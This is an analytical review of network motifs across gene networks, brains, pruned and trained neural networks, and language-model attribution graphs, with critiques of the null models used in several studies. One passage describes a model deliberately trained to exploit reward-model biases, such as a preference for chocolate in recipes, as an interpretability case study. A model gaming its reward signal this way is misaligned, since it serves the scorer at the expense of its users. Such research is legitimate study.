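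With degrees fixed, the shortage of open patterns is mostly the surplus of closed ones counted again, as in the gene networks, so it does not mean that brains avoid convergence.

Convergence is visible in neurons' degrees, which the null model holds fixed. Among the well-connected neurons of the fly brain, Lin and colleagues identified 638 "integrators", with at least five times as many input partners as output partners, and 676 "broadcasters", with the reverse ratio. Integrators tend to lie closer to the senses. The broadcasters include many cells of two types, Mi1 and Tm3, that are key to detecting motion. Neurons with strong fan-out can therefore be functionally important even though no motif search would detect them.

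Labelling neurons by type can also make open patterns informative. Earlier unlabelled searches of the worm's nervous system found nothing remarkable about chains, fan-ins and fan-outs, but Qian and colleagues found some labelled versions well above chance. In one, a sensory neuron connects to an interneuron that drives two motor neurons. Chance here was estimated by shuffling the neuron types, so the excess shows how types are arranged in the network, not that fan-out itself is unusually common.

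### Stricter comparisons and links to function

The main findings fare differently under the strictest comparison available for each:

| Finding | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of reciprocal pairs in the fly | Degrees; two distance zones | Survives both |
| Surplus of feed-forward loops in the worm | Degrees and reciprocal pairs | Survives as a count, but no motifs in the head by compression |
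| Surplus of feed-forward loops in the fly | Degrees within each brain region | Survives in most regions |
| Surplus of three-node cycles in the fly | Degrees within each brain region | Reverses in most regions |
| Surplus of closed patterns in cortex | Model based on neuron shape and cell type | Model predicts it |
| Surplus of incoherent loops among the worm's signed loops | Two ways of shuffling signs | Survives both |

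None of the surviving results includes a test of function. When researchers know what a circuit does, they learned it from experiments on particular neurons. The clearest cases involve reciprocal connections in the fly. Lin and colleagues listed 1,863 neurons that have many reciprocal connections and make most of their connections within one brain region. About 64% of them release GABA or glutamate, which are mostly inhibitory in the fly brain. The list includes the APL neurons of the mushroom bodies and the local neurons of the antennal lobes, which earlier research had already shown to provide feedback inhibition. Many of the others have no known role, but their wiring makes them good candidates for feedback inhibition, so counting reciprocal connections can help experimenters choose which neurons to examine.

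In the worm, the best link between a motif and a function involves locomotion. Qian and colleagues found that one of the most over-represented four-node patterns is a bi-fan in which two interneurons, AVB and PVC, each connect to the same two types of motor neuron. These interneurons control forward movement, so the bi-fan is certainly part of a functional circuit, but the same would be true of almost any pattern that included them. Showing that the bi-fan itself matters would require removing one of its four connections while leaving the neurons intact.

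Szilagyi and colleagues located 172 disinhibitory feedback loops in the worm, each of which could in principle act as a switch with two stable states. They propose testing this by activating or inhibiting one neuron, which they predict will produce coordinated changes in the other two and may flip the circuit from one state to the other. Coordinated changes alone would be weak evidence of a switch, because a plain chain of three neurons would produce them too. The evidence would be much stronger if the new state persisted after the stimulation ended and disappeared when the experimenter blocked the connection that closes the loop.

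## Motifs in trained and pruned artificial networks

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors. Researchers can read every weight exactly and compare the same network before and after training, which should make these networks easier to study than a worm's nervous system. But the simplest architecture rules out most small patterns in advance, and the main studies that count motifs in trained networks have not fully allowed for this.

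### What layers leave open

In a multilayer perceptron, edges run only from one layer to the next, so the network has no reciprocal pairs, cycles or triangles. Of the 13 connected three-node patterns, only the fan-in, the fan-out and the chain can occur. Of the 199 connected four-node patterns, only ten can. Only two of these, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, contain a closed ring of edges if edge direction is ignored.

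The degrees fix many of the remaining counts. Because there are no feed-forward loops, the identities for three-node patterns leave only one possible count for each open pattern, and similar reasoning covers some of the larger ones:

| Pattern | Count in a layered network | Do the degrees fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Σ k_in(k_in − 1)/2 | Yes |
| Fan-out | Σ k_out(k_out − 1)/2 | Yes |
| Chain | Σ k_in × k_out | Yes |
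| Three nodes feeding one | Σ k_in(k_in − 1)(k_in − 2)/6 | Yes |
| Four-node chain | Sum of k_in(Y) × k_out(Z) over all edges Y→Z | No |
| Bi-fan | Σ s(s − 1)/2, where s is the number of targets that two units share | No |
| Bi-parallel | Σ p(p − 1)/2, where p is the number of two-step routes from one unit to another | No |

If the random networks keep the layers and degrees fixed, the standard deviation of the fan-in count is zero, so the Z-score is zero divided by zero. A non-zero Z-score for fan-in must therefore come from random networks with different degrees or without the layers.

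Ordinary edge swaps do not preserve a network's layers. Suppose one edge runs from A in layer 1 to B in layer 2, and another from C in layer 2 to D in layer 3. Swapping their targets gives an edge from A to D, which skips a layer, and one from C to B, which stays inside layer 2. The randomized copies can therefore contain triangles, and some fan-ins become part of feed-forward loops. Compared with these copies, the real network seems to have too many open three-node patterns, although its architecture allows no other kind.

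If the random networks keep the layers but not the degrees, the Z-score for fan-in measures something quite simple. A layer of n units whose in-degrees have mean m and variance v contains

(n/2)(v + m² − m)

fan-ins. Random networks with the same numbers of units and edges in each layer have the same n and m, so only v can differ. Four edges into two units make two fan-ins if each unit gets two edges, but six if one unit gets all four. An excess of fan-ins therefore means that the inputs are spread unevenly, which a histogram of in-degrees would show more directly.

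Bi-fan counts can provide further information, but only if the null model preserves each unit's degree. Two units that each connect at random to 8 of the 400 units in a layer form about 0.01 bi-fans on average, but with 80 targets each they form about 125. A few highly connected units can therefore produce far more bi-fans than a null model that spreads the edges evenly, even if their targets are independent of each other.

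### Small perceptrons before and after training

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether training leaves motifs in a network that starts out fully connected. They trained perceptrons with 31 inputs, two hidden layers and 4 outputs to sort artificial data into four classes. In one data set, the features formed a branching hierarchy. In the other, they formed four independent groups. The team tried three sizes of network and three ways of choosing the initial weights:

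- **Normal.** The program draws each weight from a bell curve with a small spread.
- **Orthogonal.** The program constrains the initial weight matrices to be orthogonal, which helps deep networks to train quickly.
- **Glorot.** The program draws each weight from a bell curve whose spread depends on the sizes of the two layers it joins.

All the networks reached perfect accuracy on the training data.

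To get a graph, the researchers had to discard small weights. According to the preprint of the same work (Zambra, Testolin and Maritan, 2019), they fitted a bell curve to all the weights for one initialisation scheme, including those from before training and after training on each data set. They then removed every weight where the curve was at least 55% of its peak height, which means those within about 1.1 standard deviations of the mean. If the weights followed the curve exactly, about 27% would remain, or roughly 235 of the 860 in the smallest network. The researchers labelled the surviving edges strongly positive, strongly negative or mild, and searched for motifs with FANMOD, a standard program. They chose the 55% threshold partly to keep the search fast, though they report that small changes to such settings did not affect the results.

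The four-node profiles were similar for both data sets and all three initialisation schemes. Two patterns stood out, which Zambra and colleagues call the "diamond" and the "bi-parallel". These names usually refer to the same pattern, so one of the two is presumably the bi-fan. A larger network trained on images of handwritten digits gave matching results. Both patterns are also common in the protein networks that carry signals inside cells, and Zambra and colleagues suggest that artificial networks and signalling proteins may process information in similar ways.

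The preprint's own untrained networks provide the best evidence against this reading. With the orthogonal and Glorot schemes, the profile was present before training. The Glorot scheme draws the weights between two layers independently from one distribution. The largest weights are therefore a random selection, and keeping only those leaves a random layered graph. Such a graph has no motifs relative to other layered graphs with the same degrees, yet it had a sharp profile here. The most likely explanation is that the random copies did not preserve the layers. The preprint describes these copies as following "the local properties of the original network", which suggests that they preserved the degrees but not the layers.

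If so, the bi-fan and bi-parallel stand out partly because they are the only rings of three or four edges that a layered network can form. Signalling networks also tend to have layers, with one set of proteins activating the next. The two kinds of network may therefore resemble each other because both have layers, rather than because they share a computation.

Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their motifs may result from "unavoidable initial imprinting due to the topology of the model". They propose starting a network with the rarest patterns to see whether training removes them. That experiment would be useful, but a null model that kept the layers would be simpler and should come first.

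Training changed the profile most with the Normal scheme, which began with a flatter profile and learned most slowly. Zambra and colleagues suggest that a sharper initial profile may speed up learning by providing useful motifs from the start. But small initial weights could explain both the flatter profile and the slower learning. They tend to slow learning directly by weakening the error signals that pass back through the layers. They also leave fewer edges above a cut-off based on the initial and trained weights together, and Z-scores tend to be smaller when there are fewer edges. Keeping the same number of edges before and after training would remove the effect of edge count on the Z-scores.

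The five-node results differed more between the data sets, but Zambra and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the differences come from the data, the initial weights or noise in the training.

### Three hundred and fifty pruned networks

Pruning is a less arbitrary way to get a sparse graph, because the pruned network still has to do its task. In magnitude pruning, a program repeatedly removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the network. In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) applied this method to 350 networks that started with different random weights. All 350 learned from 10 million simulated flights to work out what forces a simulated hawkmoth must apply to move from one given state to another.

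Each network had 10 inputs, 7 outputs and hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 units, which gives 330,512 weights. Pruning to 98% sparsity leaves about 6,600. Zahn and colleagues recorded the surviving connections between each pair of neighbouring layers in a matrix of ones and zeros. Multiplying two successive matrices gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of units, and adding these up gives the number of chains. Zahn and colleagues compared each network with 1,000 random networks that had the same layers and the same number of connections in each layer.

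At 98% sparsity, chains of three and four nodes were much rarer than in the random networks, and the other six patterns were much more common. The average Z-score for every pattern had a magnitude of roughly 10 or more. The scores for fan-out and the bi-fan levelled off at around 20 as pruning continued, while those for fan-in and the bi-parallel kept rising. The 350 networks had similar profiles, and Zahn and colleagues conclude that training produces a characteristic pattern of motifs.

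The degrees would fix five of the eight counts, but the null model does not preserve degrees. The scores for these five patterns are therefore scores for the degrees. The excess of fan-ins and fan-outs means that some units kept many more connections than others. The shortage of chains is more interesting. In a layer of n units, the number of chains through the layer is

n(c + m_in × m_out)

where c is the covariance between the units' in-degrees and out-degrees, and m_in and m_out are their means. The random networks place incoming and outgoing edges independently, so their average c is zero. A shortage of chains means that c is negative overall, or in other words that units with many inputs tend to have few outputs.

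Units that lost all their outputs but kept some inputs would contribute to the shortage of chains, because they add fan-ins but no chains. Zahn and colleagues describe a clean-up step that removes the connections of units that have lost their inputs. If units without outputs remained, they could explain part of the shortage even though they don't affect the network's output.

Zahn and colleagues instead infer that the network needs a minimum number of chains from the way the chain Z-score levels off. The network certainly needs routes from input to output, but the Z-score is poor evidence for a minimum, because it can stay level while the counts used to calculate it keep changing.

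One of the counts also seems to be wrong. For one network at 98% sparsity, Zahn and colleagues report 64,249 fan-ins with two inputs and 64,182 with three. These numbers cannot both be right, because the network has 1,223 units that can receive input, and spreading the 64,249 pairs of inputs as evenly as possible among them would still give about 188,000 sets of three. The numbers would make sense if the program counted pairs both times but left out units with exactly two inputs the second time. The difference of 67 would then be the number of such units. This would also explain why the two patterns had such similar scores at every level of pruning, which Zahn and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the patterns themselves.

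Uneven degrees produce large excesses of both the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, so their scores cannot be interpreted until someone repeats the test with each unit's degrees held fixed. The two motifs could still reflect structure that the degrees don't explain. Repeating the test would need no new training, because the pruned networks already exist.

Zahn and colleagues did not compare their networks with untrained or randomly pruned ones, though they propose random pruning as a future experiment. Random pruning should give Z-scores near zero for these counts, apart from the effects of the clean-up step, because removing connections at random produces the same kind of network as the null model, and retraining the remaining weights does not change which connections exist. Magnitude pruning of an untrained network would give the same result if the initial weights in each layer were independent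 and had the same distribution.

This supports Zahn and colleagues. Their large scores are unlikely to be an automatic result of removing small weights, so training, or the cycle of pruning and retraining, must have made the degrees uneven. But this might happen with almost any task, because some inputs matter more than others and the units that use them may keep larger weights. A better control would be to train the same architecture on a different task, or on the same flights with the correct answers shuffled, and prune it in the same way. If the profiles were still the same, we could learn little about flight control from them.

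### Training every possible small network

The two counting studies start with one architecture and count the motifs present after training. Talpir and Schneidman (2026) took the reverse approach in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*. They fixed the wiring, trained the weights and tested what the network could learn, for every possible wiring of three or four neurons without self-connections, including those with cycles.

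Their tasks were all the Boolean functions, which assign an output of 0 or 1 to each combination of binary inputs. Three neurons allow 64 wirings and 256 functions, and four allow 4,096 wirings and 65,536 functions. The input sets the starting state of the neurons, which update together three times, and a separate readout neuron turns their final state into the answer. The researchers trained each wiring on each function from ten random starting points, and counted the pair as a success if at least one attempt gave the right output for every input.

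Most networks could compute only a few functions exactly, although many could give the right output for most inputs. Networks with more connections generally did better, but some sparse networks did better than denser ones. Wirings with reciprocal pairs or three-node cycles did especially well.

Talpir and Schneidman also looked for "minimal solvers", wirings that can compute a function but can't if any of their connections are removed. Wirings with short cycles were minimal solvers for many functions, so the connections in those cycles were necessary for computing those functions. This is strong evidence about the wiring because they trained every network the same way and tested all the alternatives.

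However, the advantage of cycles comes partly from how the task is set up. The network receives its input only once, and a neuron can't store its own state because it has no self-connection. After three updates, an input can affect a neuron only through a route of exactly three edges. An acyclic network of three neurons has no such route, so its output is the same for every input and it can compute only two of the 256 functions. An acyclic network of four neurons has at most one such route, so its output can depend on only one of the four inputs, which allows at most four of the 65,536 functions.

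A three-node cycle, by contrast, brings each input back to its own neuron after three updates. The cycle thus serves as memory, so the readout neuron still has all three inputs available and can in principle compute the 104 functions that need only a single threshold. If the input stayed on throughout, or if neurons could connect to themselves, acyclic wirings would do better and the advantage of cycles might shrink.

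Talpir and Schneidman's work on larger networks partly addresses this concern. Adding short cycles still increased what the networks could compute, and networks with short cycles did better than both acyclic networks and controls matched for reachability (which neurons can influence which others). The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that short cycles do more than let signals reach their destination. Adding a few sparsely connected interneurons also greatly increased capacity.

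These experiments make it more plausible that short cycles are useful in brains too, but they do not establish that brains have a surplus of reciprocal pairs because of this usefulness.

### Coherent and incoherent loops

A network with connections that skip layers can contain feed-forward loops, and the signs of its weights make each loop coherent or incoherent. *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of loop. The study began with an observation about neuroevolution, a family of methods in which a program evolves both the wiring and the weights of a network. Zhang, the lead author, recalls in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that some evolved networks learned faster and coped better with noise, and that these differences seemed to be related to the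 wiring. But evolved networks differ in many ways at once, and the team found that neuroevolution gave them almost no control over individual motifs.

The researchers therefore studied the motifs directly. The control was a "collider", which lacks the loop's edge from X to Y and is simply a fan-in. They analysed the motifs in four ways:

- **Static.** They sampled many combinations of weights and examined the outputs that each motif could produce.
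- **Dynamic.** They followed motifs through small, continuous changes of the kind that gradient descent makes.
- **Fixed networks.** They trained whole networks whose wiring did not change.
- **Evolved networks.** They returned to networks in which the wiring could also evolve.

Zhang and colleagues added the fixed-network analysis after reviewers asked for a clearer link between single motifs and whole networks. They analysed 882,000 motifs and ran 97,240 training experiments with fixed networks. They report that incoherent loops could represent more than coherent ones and were numerically more stable. Networks with coherent loops first learned the parts of the task where the output changes most steeply, while those with incoherent loops learned more evenly, according to Zhang. The incoherent networks were also more resistant to noise during and after training. The noise tests covered standard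 reinforcement-learning tasks and applications in biology, chemistry and medicine.

These results make sense mathematically. Suppose that X affects Z directly with weight a, and also through Y with weights b and then c. A small change in X changes Z by approximately

a + sbc

times as much, where s is the slope of Y's response curve and Z simply adds its inputs. In a coherent loop the two terms have the same sign and add up, while in an incoherent loop they partly cancel. If a is 1 and sbc has a size of 0.5, the coherent loop multiplies a small change by 1.5 and the incoherent loop by only 0.5. The coherent loop therefore has steeper gradients, and noise in X has three times as much effect on its output.

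Cancellation can also explain the greater range of outputs. Let Y be X − 1 when X is above 1 and zero otherwise, and let Z be X − 2Y. As X rises from 0 to 2, Z rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. A coherent loop cannot do this if its units' response curves never decrease, because both paths always push Z in the same direction. Some incoherent gene loops also have an output that peaks at an intermediate input. But the pulses and delays seen in gene loops have no counterpart in an ordinary feed-forward network, because its units have no timing of their own.

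The same calculation suggests that incoherent loops may be robust because they are less sensitive to X. They weaken the signal in X as well as the noise, and smaller weights in a coherent loop would do that too. Comparing coherent and incoherent loops with the same overall sensitivity would show whether the wiring helps in any other way. Gradient descent can also change a weight's sign, which turns one kind of loop into the other, so researchers need to hold the signs fixed or reclassify the loops after training.

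In *Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, an account from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, team member Jesper Tegnér says the patterns "had functional significance in an AI system". That is fair if it means that changing the kind of loop changed how the networks behaved. But it is not evidence that incoherent loops are common in cells because they resist noise. Gene loops work through slow chemical processes, while the networks in this study learned by adjusting weights.

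### Motifs by design

Other researchers have built mixtures of motifs into artificial networks. *CircuitNet* (2023) was an early attempt, motivated by the complaint that many networks can model only one or two of the circuit motifs found in brains. *Functional building blocks of neural networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) classifies 13 motifs into a three-level hierarchy according to their dynamics. The proportions of motifs at these levels strongly affected the network's collective activity. By building chosen mixtures into recurrent networks, the researchers could increase either robustness or flexibility.

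A trade-off between robustness and flexibility is more believable than a single best motif, since a network that resists disturbances may also respond less to new inputs. But it is difficult to change the mixture of motifs without changing other properties of the network. If the 13 motifs are the connected three-node patterns, they have between two and six edges each, and only some contain reciprocal pairs or cycles. A mixture with more of the dense patterns may therefore also have more connections and more feedback. An experimenter would have to hold the number of connections and the amount of feedback fixed to attribute the effect to a particular motif.

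When researchers impose a network's wiring, they decide which motifs it has. Their results can therefore support claims about behaviour and causal role in those networks, but can't explain why training would produce a motif. The evolved networks of Zhang and colleagues come closer to explaining why a motif arises, because selection can change their wiring. The most useful experiment would compare networks trained or evolved with and without the pressure that might favour the motif, following Xiong and colleagues' design for gene circuits.

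The signs of the weights would be a good outcome to measure. A network with three layers of ten units, and every possible edge from each layer to all later ones, contains 1,000 feed-forward loops before training, and that count reflects only the designer's choices. But if the initial weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about half of the loops should be coherent. Researchers could train many copies with and without noise, then compare how far training shifts the proportion of coherent loops.

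If noisy training repeatedly produced more incoherent loops, that would be evidence that noise favours them. The loops could still be a by-product of some other change, such as a general increase in negative weights. Researchers could check this by shuffling the signs among the trained network's edges. They could then cut edges in the incoherent loops and see whether performance under noise fell more than when they cut equally large weights elsewhere.

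## Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs of language models

A large language model has billions of weights, so a graph of all its units and connections would be too large to read. Researchers at Anthropic instead draw attribution graphs, which show what influenced one output on one prompt. Feed-forward loops are common in these graphs, and the researchers have compared them with the loops in gene networks. The loops have the same shape in both, but the way attribution graphs are built makes these loops more likely, and the loop's best-known function in cells depends on a delay that has no counterpart in attribution graphs.

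### How an attribution graph is made

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for building attribution graphs. The models in the paper consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input.

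A single perceptron unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor choice of node. The researchers therefore train a "transcoder" to substitute for the perceptrons. It has far more units, called features, and only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the word "digital". In the cross-layer transcoders the group prefers, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, has 30 million features.

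The remaining steps apply to one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model, record which earlier positions each attention layer draws on, and keep these patterns fixed. Also fix the factors that scale each layer's input.
2. Replace the perceptrons with the transcoder, and add an error term wherever its output differs from the original. The substitute then reproduces the model's numbers exactly on this prompt.
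3. Make a node for each active feature, each input token (a word or piece of a word), each error term and each likely output token.
4. Draw an edge from each source s to each later target t, with weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active only if this total exceeds a threshold.

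Edge weights in an attribution graph depend on the prompt, because each is the source feature's activation multiplied by its weight to the target feature. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, the edge is 2. On a prompt where its activation is 1, the edge is 0.5, and on a prompt where it is inactive, the graph has no node for it. An attribution graph therefore shows what passed along the connections on one prompt, unlike a connectome, which shows which connections exist.

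Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges and I is the identity matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say that they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable.

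A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, and published diagrams usually show these groups.

### How the method affects the number of loops

Simple perceptrons cannot contain feed-forward loops, but attribution graphs can contain many, because a feature's output stays in the residual stream and can act directly on features in any later layer. If ten features in ten successive layers, all at the same position in the text, each have an edge to every later one, they form 120 feed-forward loops and no open three-node patterns. The skip connections that make this possible are part of the architecture, so an untrained model would have them too.

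Pruning removes most edges, but it tends to keep nodes that reach the output by several routes, because the program adds up influence over all paths. Suppose node X supplies 20% of the output node's input directly, and also supplies half of the input to node Y, which supplies another 40% of the output node's input. X then has an influence of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A node with the same direct edge but no route through Y has an influence of 0.2. A cut-off between these two values removes that node but keeps X, which forms a feed-forward loop with Y and the output.

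The number of nodes also depends heavily on the threshold. One graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95% and 27 at 70%, so the number of possible three-node sets fell from about 2.2 million to 2,925.

The type of transcoder can also affect how many feed-forward loops a graph contains. Paths from input to output averaged 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. For a prompt whose answer is Copenhagen's country, by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into first-layer features. Copenhagen features in successive layers can form many feed-forward loops if their skip edges survive pruning, and merging the features removes those loops even though the underlying model is the same.

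Groups of similar features increase the number of feed-forward loops further. In an example where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" and six promote outputs that start with D. The "Digital" group acts on the output both directly and through the D group. This is a single loop if each group is drawn as one supernode, but the full graph can contain 3 × 6 = 18 loops for one output node.

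The graph leaves out some influences because the researchers fix the attention patterns, so it does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another. For example, if "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the model can predict "Sally" by finding what followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows an influence from the earlier "Sally" but not how the model found it. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, that include nodes for attention and information about why each one attends where it does. Adding these nodes would change any motif count.

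The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If X suppresses Y completely, neither Y nor any loop containing it appears in the graph, so counts of signed loops are likely to miss some loops that involve inhibition.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combine with features for saying a capital to promote "say Austin" features, which promote the output.

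There are direct edges as well. The researchers describe three cases in which a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediate node:

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | "say Austin" | The output "Austin" |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" | The output "Austin" |
| "Dallas" | "Texas" | "Austin" |

Both paths raise Z, and Lindsey and colleagues note that this corresponds to a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's taxonomy. They make the comparison in a list of structures they often saw, but they give no count or null model and do not claim that the loop filters anything. They describe the direct route from Dallas to Austin as a shortcut alongside genuine two-step reasoning.

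To test the graph, they inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting the activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

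Changing the state features changes the answer in the predicted way, which is good evidence that they have a causal role. The evidence about the loop is weaker because none of these interventions removes only the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". Inhibiting "Dallas" interrupts both the direct and indirect paths. The California swap changes only the indirect path and shows that it can outweigh the direct one, at least when the researchers activate the new features strongly enough.

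Another of their examples shows that a small edge can still matter, because a small contribution can decide the output when the alternatives are close. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to satisfy certain biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for these biases promoted "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients, forming another coherent loop. Lindsey and colleagues describe this pathway as quite weak compared with others that did not depend on the bias features, yet inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

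### Another meaning of "motif"

Researchers who study the insides of artificial networks sometimes use "motif" for something other than an over-represented subgraph. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and defined a circuit motif as a recurring abstract pattern in circuits. They credit systems biology for the idea, but they found their motifs by inspecting what units respond to and how the weights connect them. They give three examples:

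- **Equivariance.** A family of units detects the same feature at different angles, and the weights into these units rotate along with the angle.
- **Unioning over cases.** The network detects dog heads facing left and right along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to both.
- **Superposition.** The network has a unit that detects cars, but in the next layer it spreads this information over units that mainly detect dogs.

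A subgraph count could not identify any of these. In the dog-head circuit, the units for each direction excite the next unit on their own side and inhibit the one on the other side. If the signs are ignored, this is a bi-fan, and densely connected layers contain many bi-fans. The circuit is a union of two cases because one side responds to heads facing left and the other to heads facing right.

Olah and colleagues therefore work out what a circuit computes before looking for it elsewhere, whereas the statistical method looks for the function of a pattern already found to be frequent. Their approach gives better evidence of function. For the curve detectors, they followed their account of how the detectors work to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, which behaved much like the original. But they cannot say how common a motif is without counting it. They call their evidence that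 the same features and circuits form in different networks anecdotal.

Lindsey and colleagues took the name of their loop from the statistical literature but found the loop itself by inspection. Their comparison therefore establishes the shape and signs of some loops in the graph, but not that such loops are over-represented.

### A count of 99 graphs

In February 2026, Michael J. Kenney tried to supply the missing statistics by counting three-node patterns in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public platform for this kind of research. The graphs covered tasks such as arithmetic, coding and factual recall, and he compared each with 1,000 randomised versions. He reported the results in an unreviewed post. An online forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule about how posts are written, so the rejection is not evidence against the numbers. Lin and colleagues at Neuronpedia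 later listed his tool among community projects, with a link to the code.

Kenney's post describes random networks that keep each node's in-degree and out-degree and allow edges only from earlier layers to later ones. This would be a sensible null model, but it is incompatible with the results:

| Pattern | Reported result | What the described null model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | Mean Z of +25.7 | Any value |
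| Chain | Mean Z of +19.8 | Exactly −25.7 |
| Three-node cycle | Under-represented in 98% of graphs | No Z-score |
| Five main patterns with reciprocal pairs | Mean Z between −15 and −17 | No Z-score |

With the degrees fixed, each extra feed-forward loop in an acyclic graph means one fewer open chain, so their Z-scores must be equal and opposite. The post doesn't make entirely clear whether its second pattern is the chain or the fan-out, but the same identity means that neither can be over-represented when the loop is.

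The results for cycles and reciprocal pairs are also impossible. If all edges run forward, neither the real graph nor any randomised copy can contain these patterns, so they have no Z-score. Negative Z-scores require random networks that contain them, so the null model cannot have been the one described.

A graph with four edges shows how a null model without the forward constraint can produce all the reported signs. Take 1→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 3→4. Only one other simple graph on the same labelled nodes has the same degrees:

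| Edges | Feed-forward loops | Chains | Fan-outs | Patterns with a reciprocal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→3, 1→4, 2→3, 3→2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the null model gives both graphs equal probability, the original has a Z-score of +1 for loops, +1 for chains, and −1 for the pattern with a reciprocal pair. The original has more chains because the other graph has some of its edges in a reciprocal pair. If the null model forbids cycles and reciprocal pairs, only the original graph remains, so no pattern has a Z-score.

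Requiring edges to point forward can also greatly increase the number of feed-forward loops expected by chance in a real attribution graph. One of Kenney's graphs, from a prompt that the model refused to answer, has 69 nodes and 876 edges. If the nodes have a fixed order and the edges fall at random among the 2,346 forward pairs, the expected number of loops is about 2,700, more than double the roughly 1,100 expected if the edges can point either way. This calculation ignores degrees and the fact that features in the same layer cannot connect, but it shows that such a dense graph can contain thousands of loops by chance.

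Kenney also reports that graphs from different tasks had similar motif profiles, and interprets this as a universal structural backbone. The similarities between tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.998, where 1 means the profiles have the same shape. But all the graphs are acyclic, so a null model with cycles will give all of them a shortage of cycles and reciprocal pairs, which makes their profiles more alike. The null model described in the post would be no better for comparing tasks, because it would give every graph with an excess of feed-forward loops exactly the same profile.

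Pruning can change the profile about as much as switching to another model. Kenney compared Claude Haiku with two open models on one prompt and found similarities between 0.86 and 0.91. When he varied the pruning threshold on a single graph, the similarities ranged from 0.84 to 0.99.

So it remains unknown whether attribution graphs have more feed-forward loops than their degrees and forward direction would produce. Researchers can repeat the test with edge swaps that reject any new edge the model's architecture does not permit, such as one from a later layer to an earlier layer or from a later word to an earlier word. To account for pruning, they would have to randomise the full graph, then prune each copy by the same rule before counting loops.

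### The same shape without the delay

Even a real excess of feed-forward loops would not show that they function as they do in *E. coli*, where a coherent loop with an AND gate filters out brief signals because the intermediate regulator, Y, takes time to accumulate. In a language model, a single forward pass computes each feature once at each position. Features have no production rate or half-life, so a loop cannot filter signals by duration within that pass.

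The graph also doesn't show whether Z acts as an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose X and Y contribute 3 and 4 to Z's input. If Z's threshold is 5, Z needs both contributions to activate. If the threshold is 2, either is enough. The two edges and the total input of 7 are the same in both cases.

Without a delay, the loop may do nothing that a single edge could not. Let x be the activation of X, and let Y have the same activation as X if x is above 2, and zero otherwise. Z adds the two and outputs the total if it exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. Z's activation is therefore zero when x is 2.5 or less, and 2x when x is larger. If we remove Y and double the weight of the direct edge from X to Z, Z has the same activation as before for every positive x. In a cell, by contrast, the loop would respond later than the single edge when the signal appeared.

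Kenney suggests that feed-forward loops in language models may check that evidence arrives by both paths, but he leaves open whether they filter anything as gene loops do. Both paths start at the same node, X, so the intermediate node, Y, does not independently confirm X unless it also has an input of its own. AraC, for example, is a Y node with arabinose as a separate input. A circuit that responds only when two different words occur together needs inputs from both words, whether or not it also contains a feed-forward loop.

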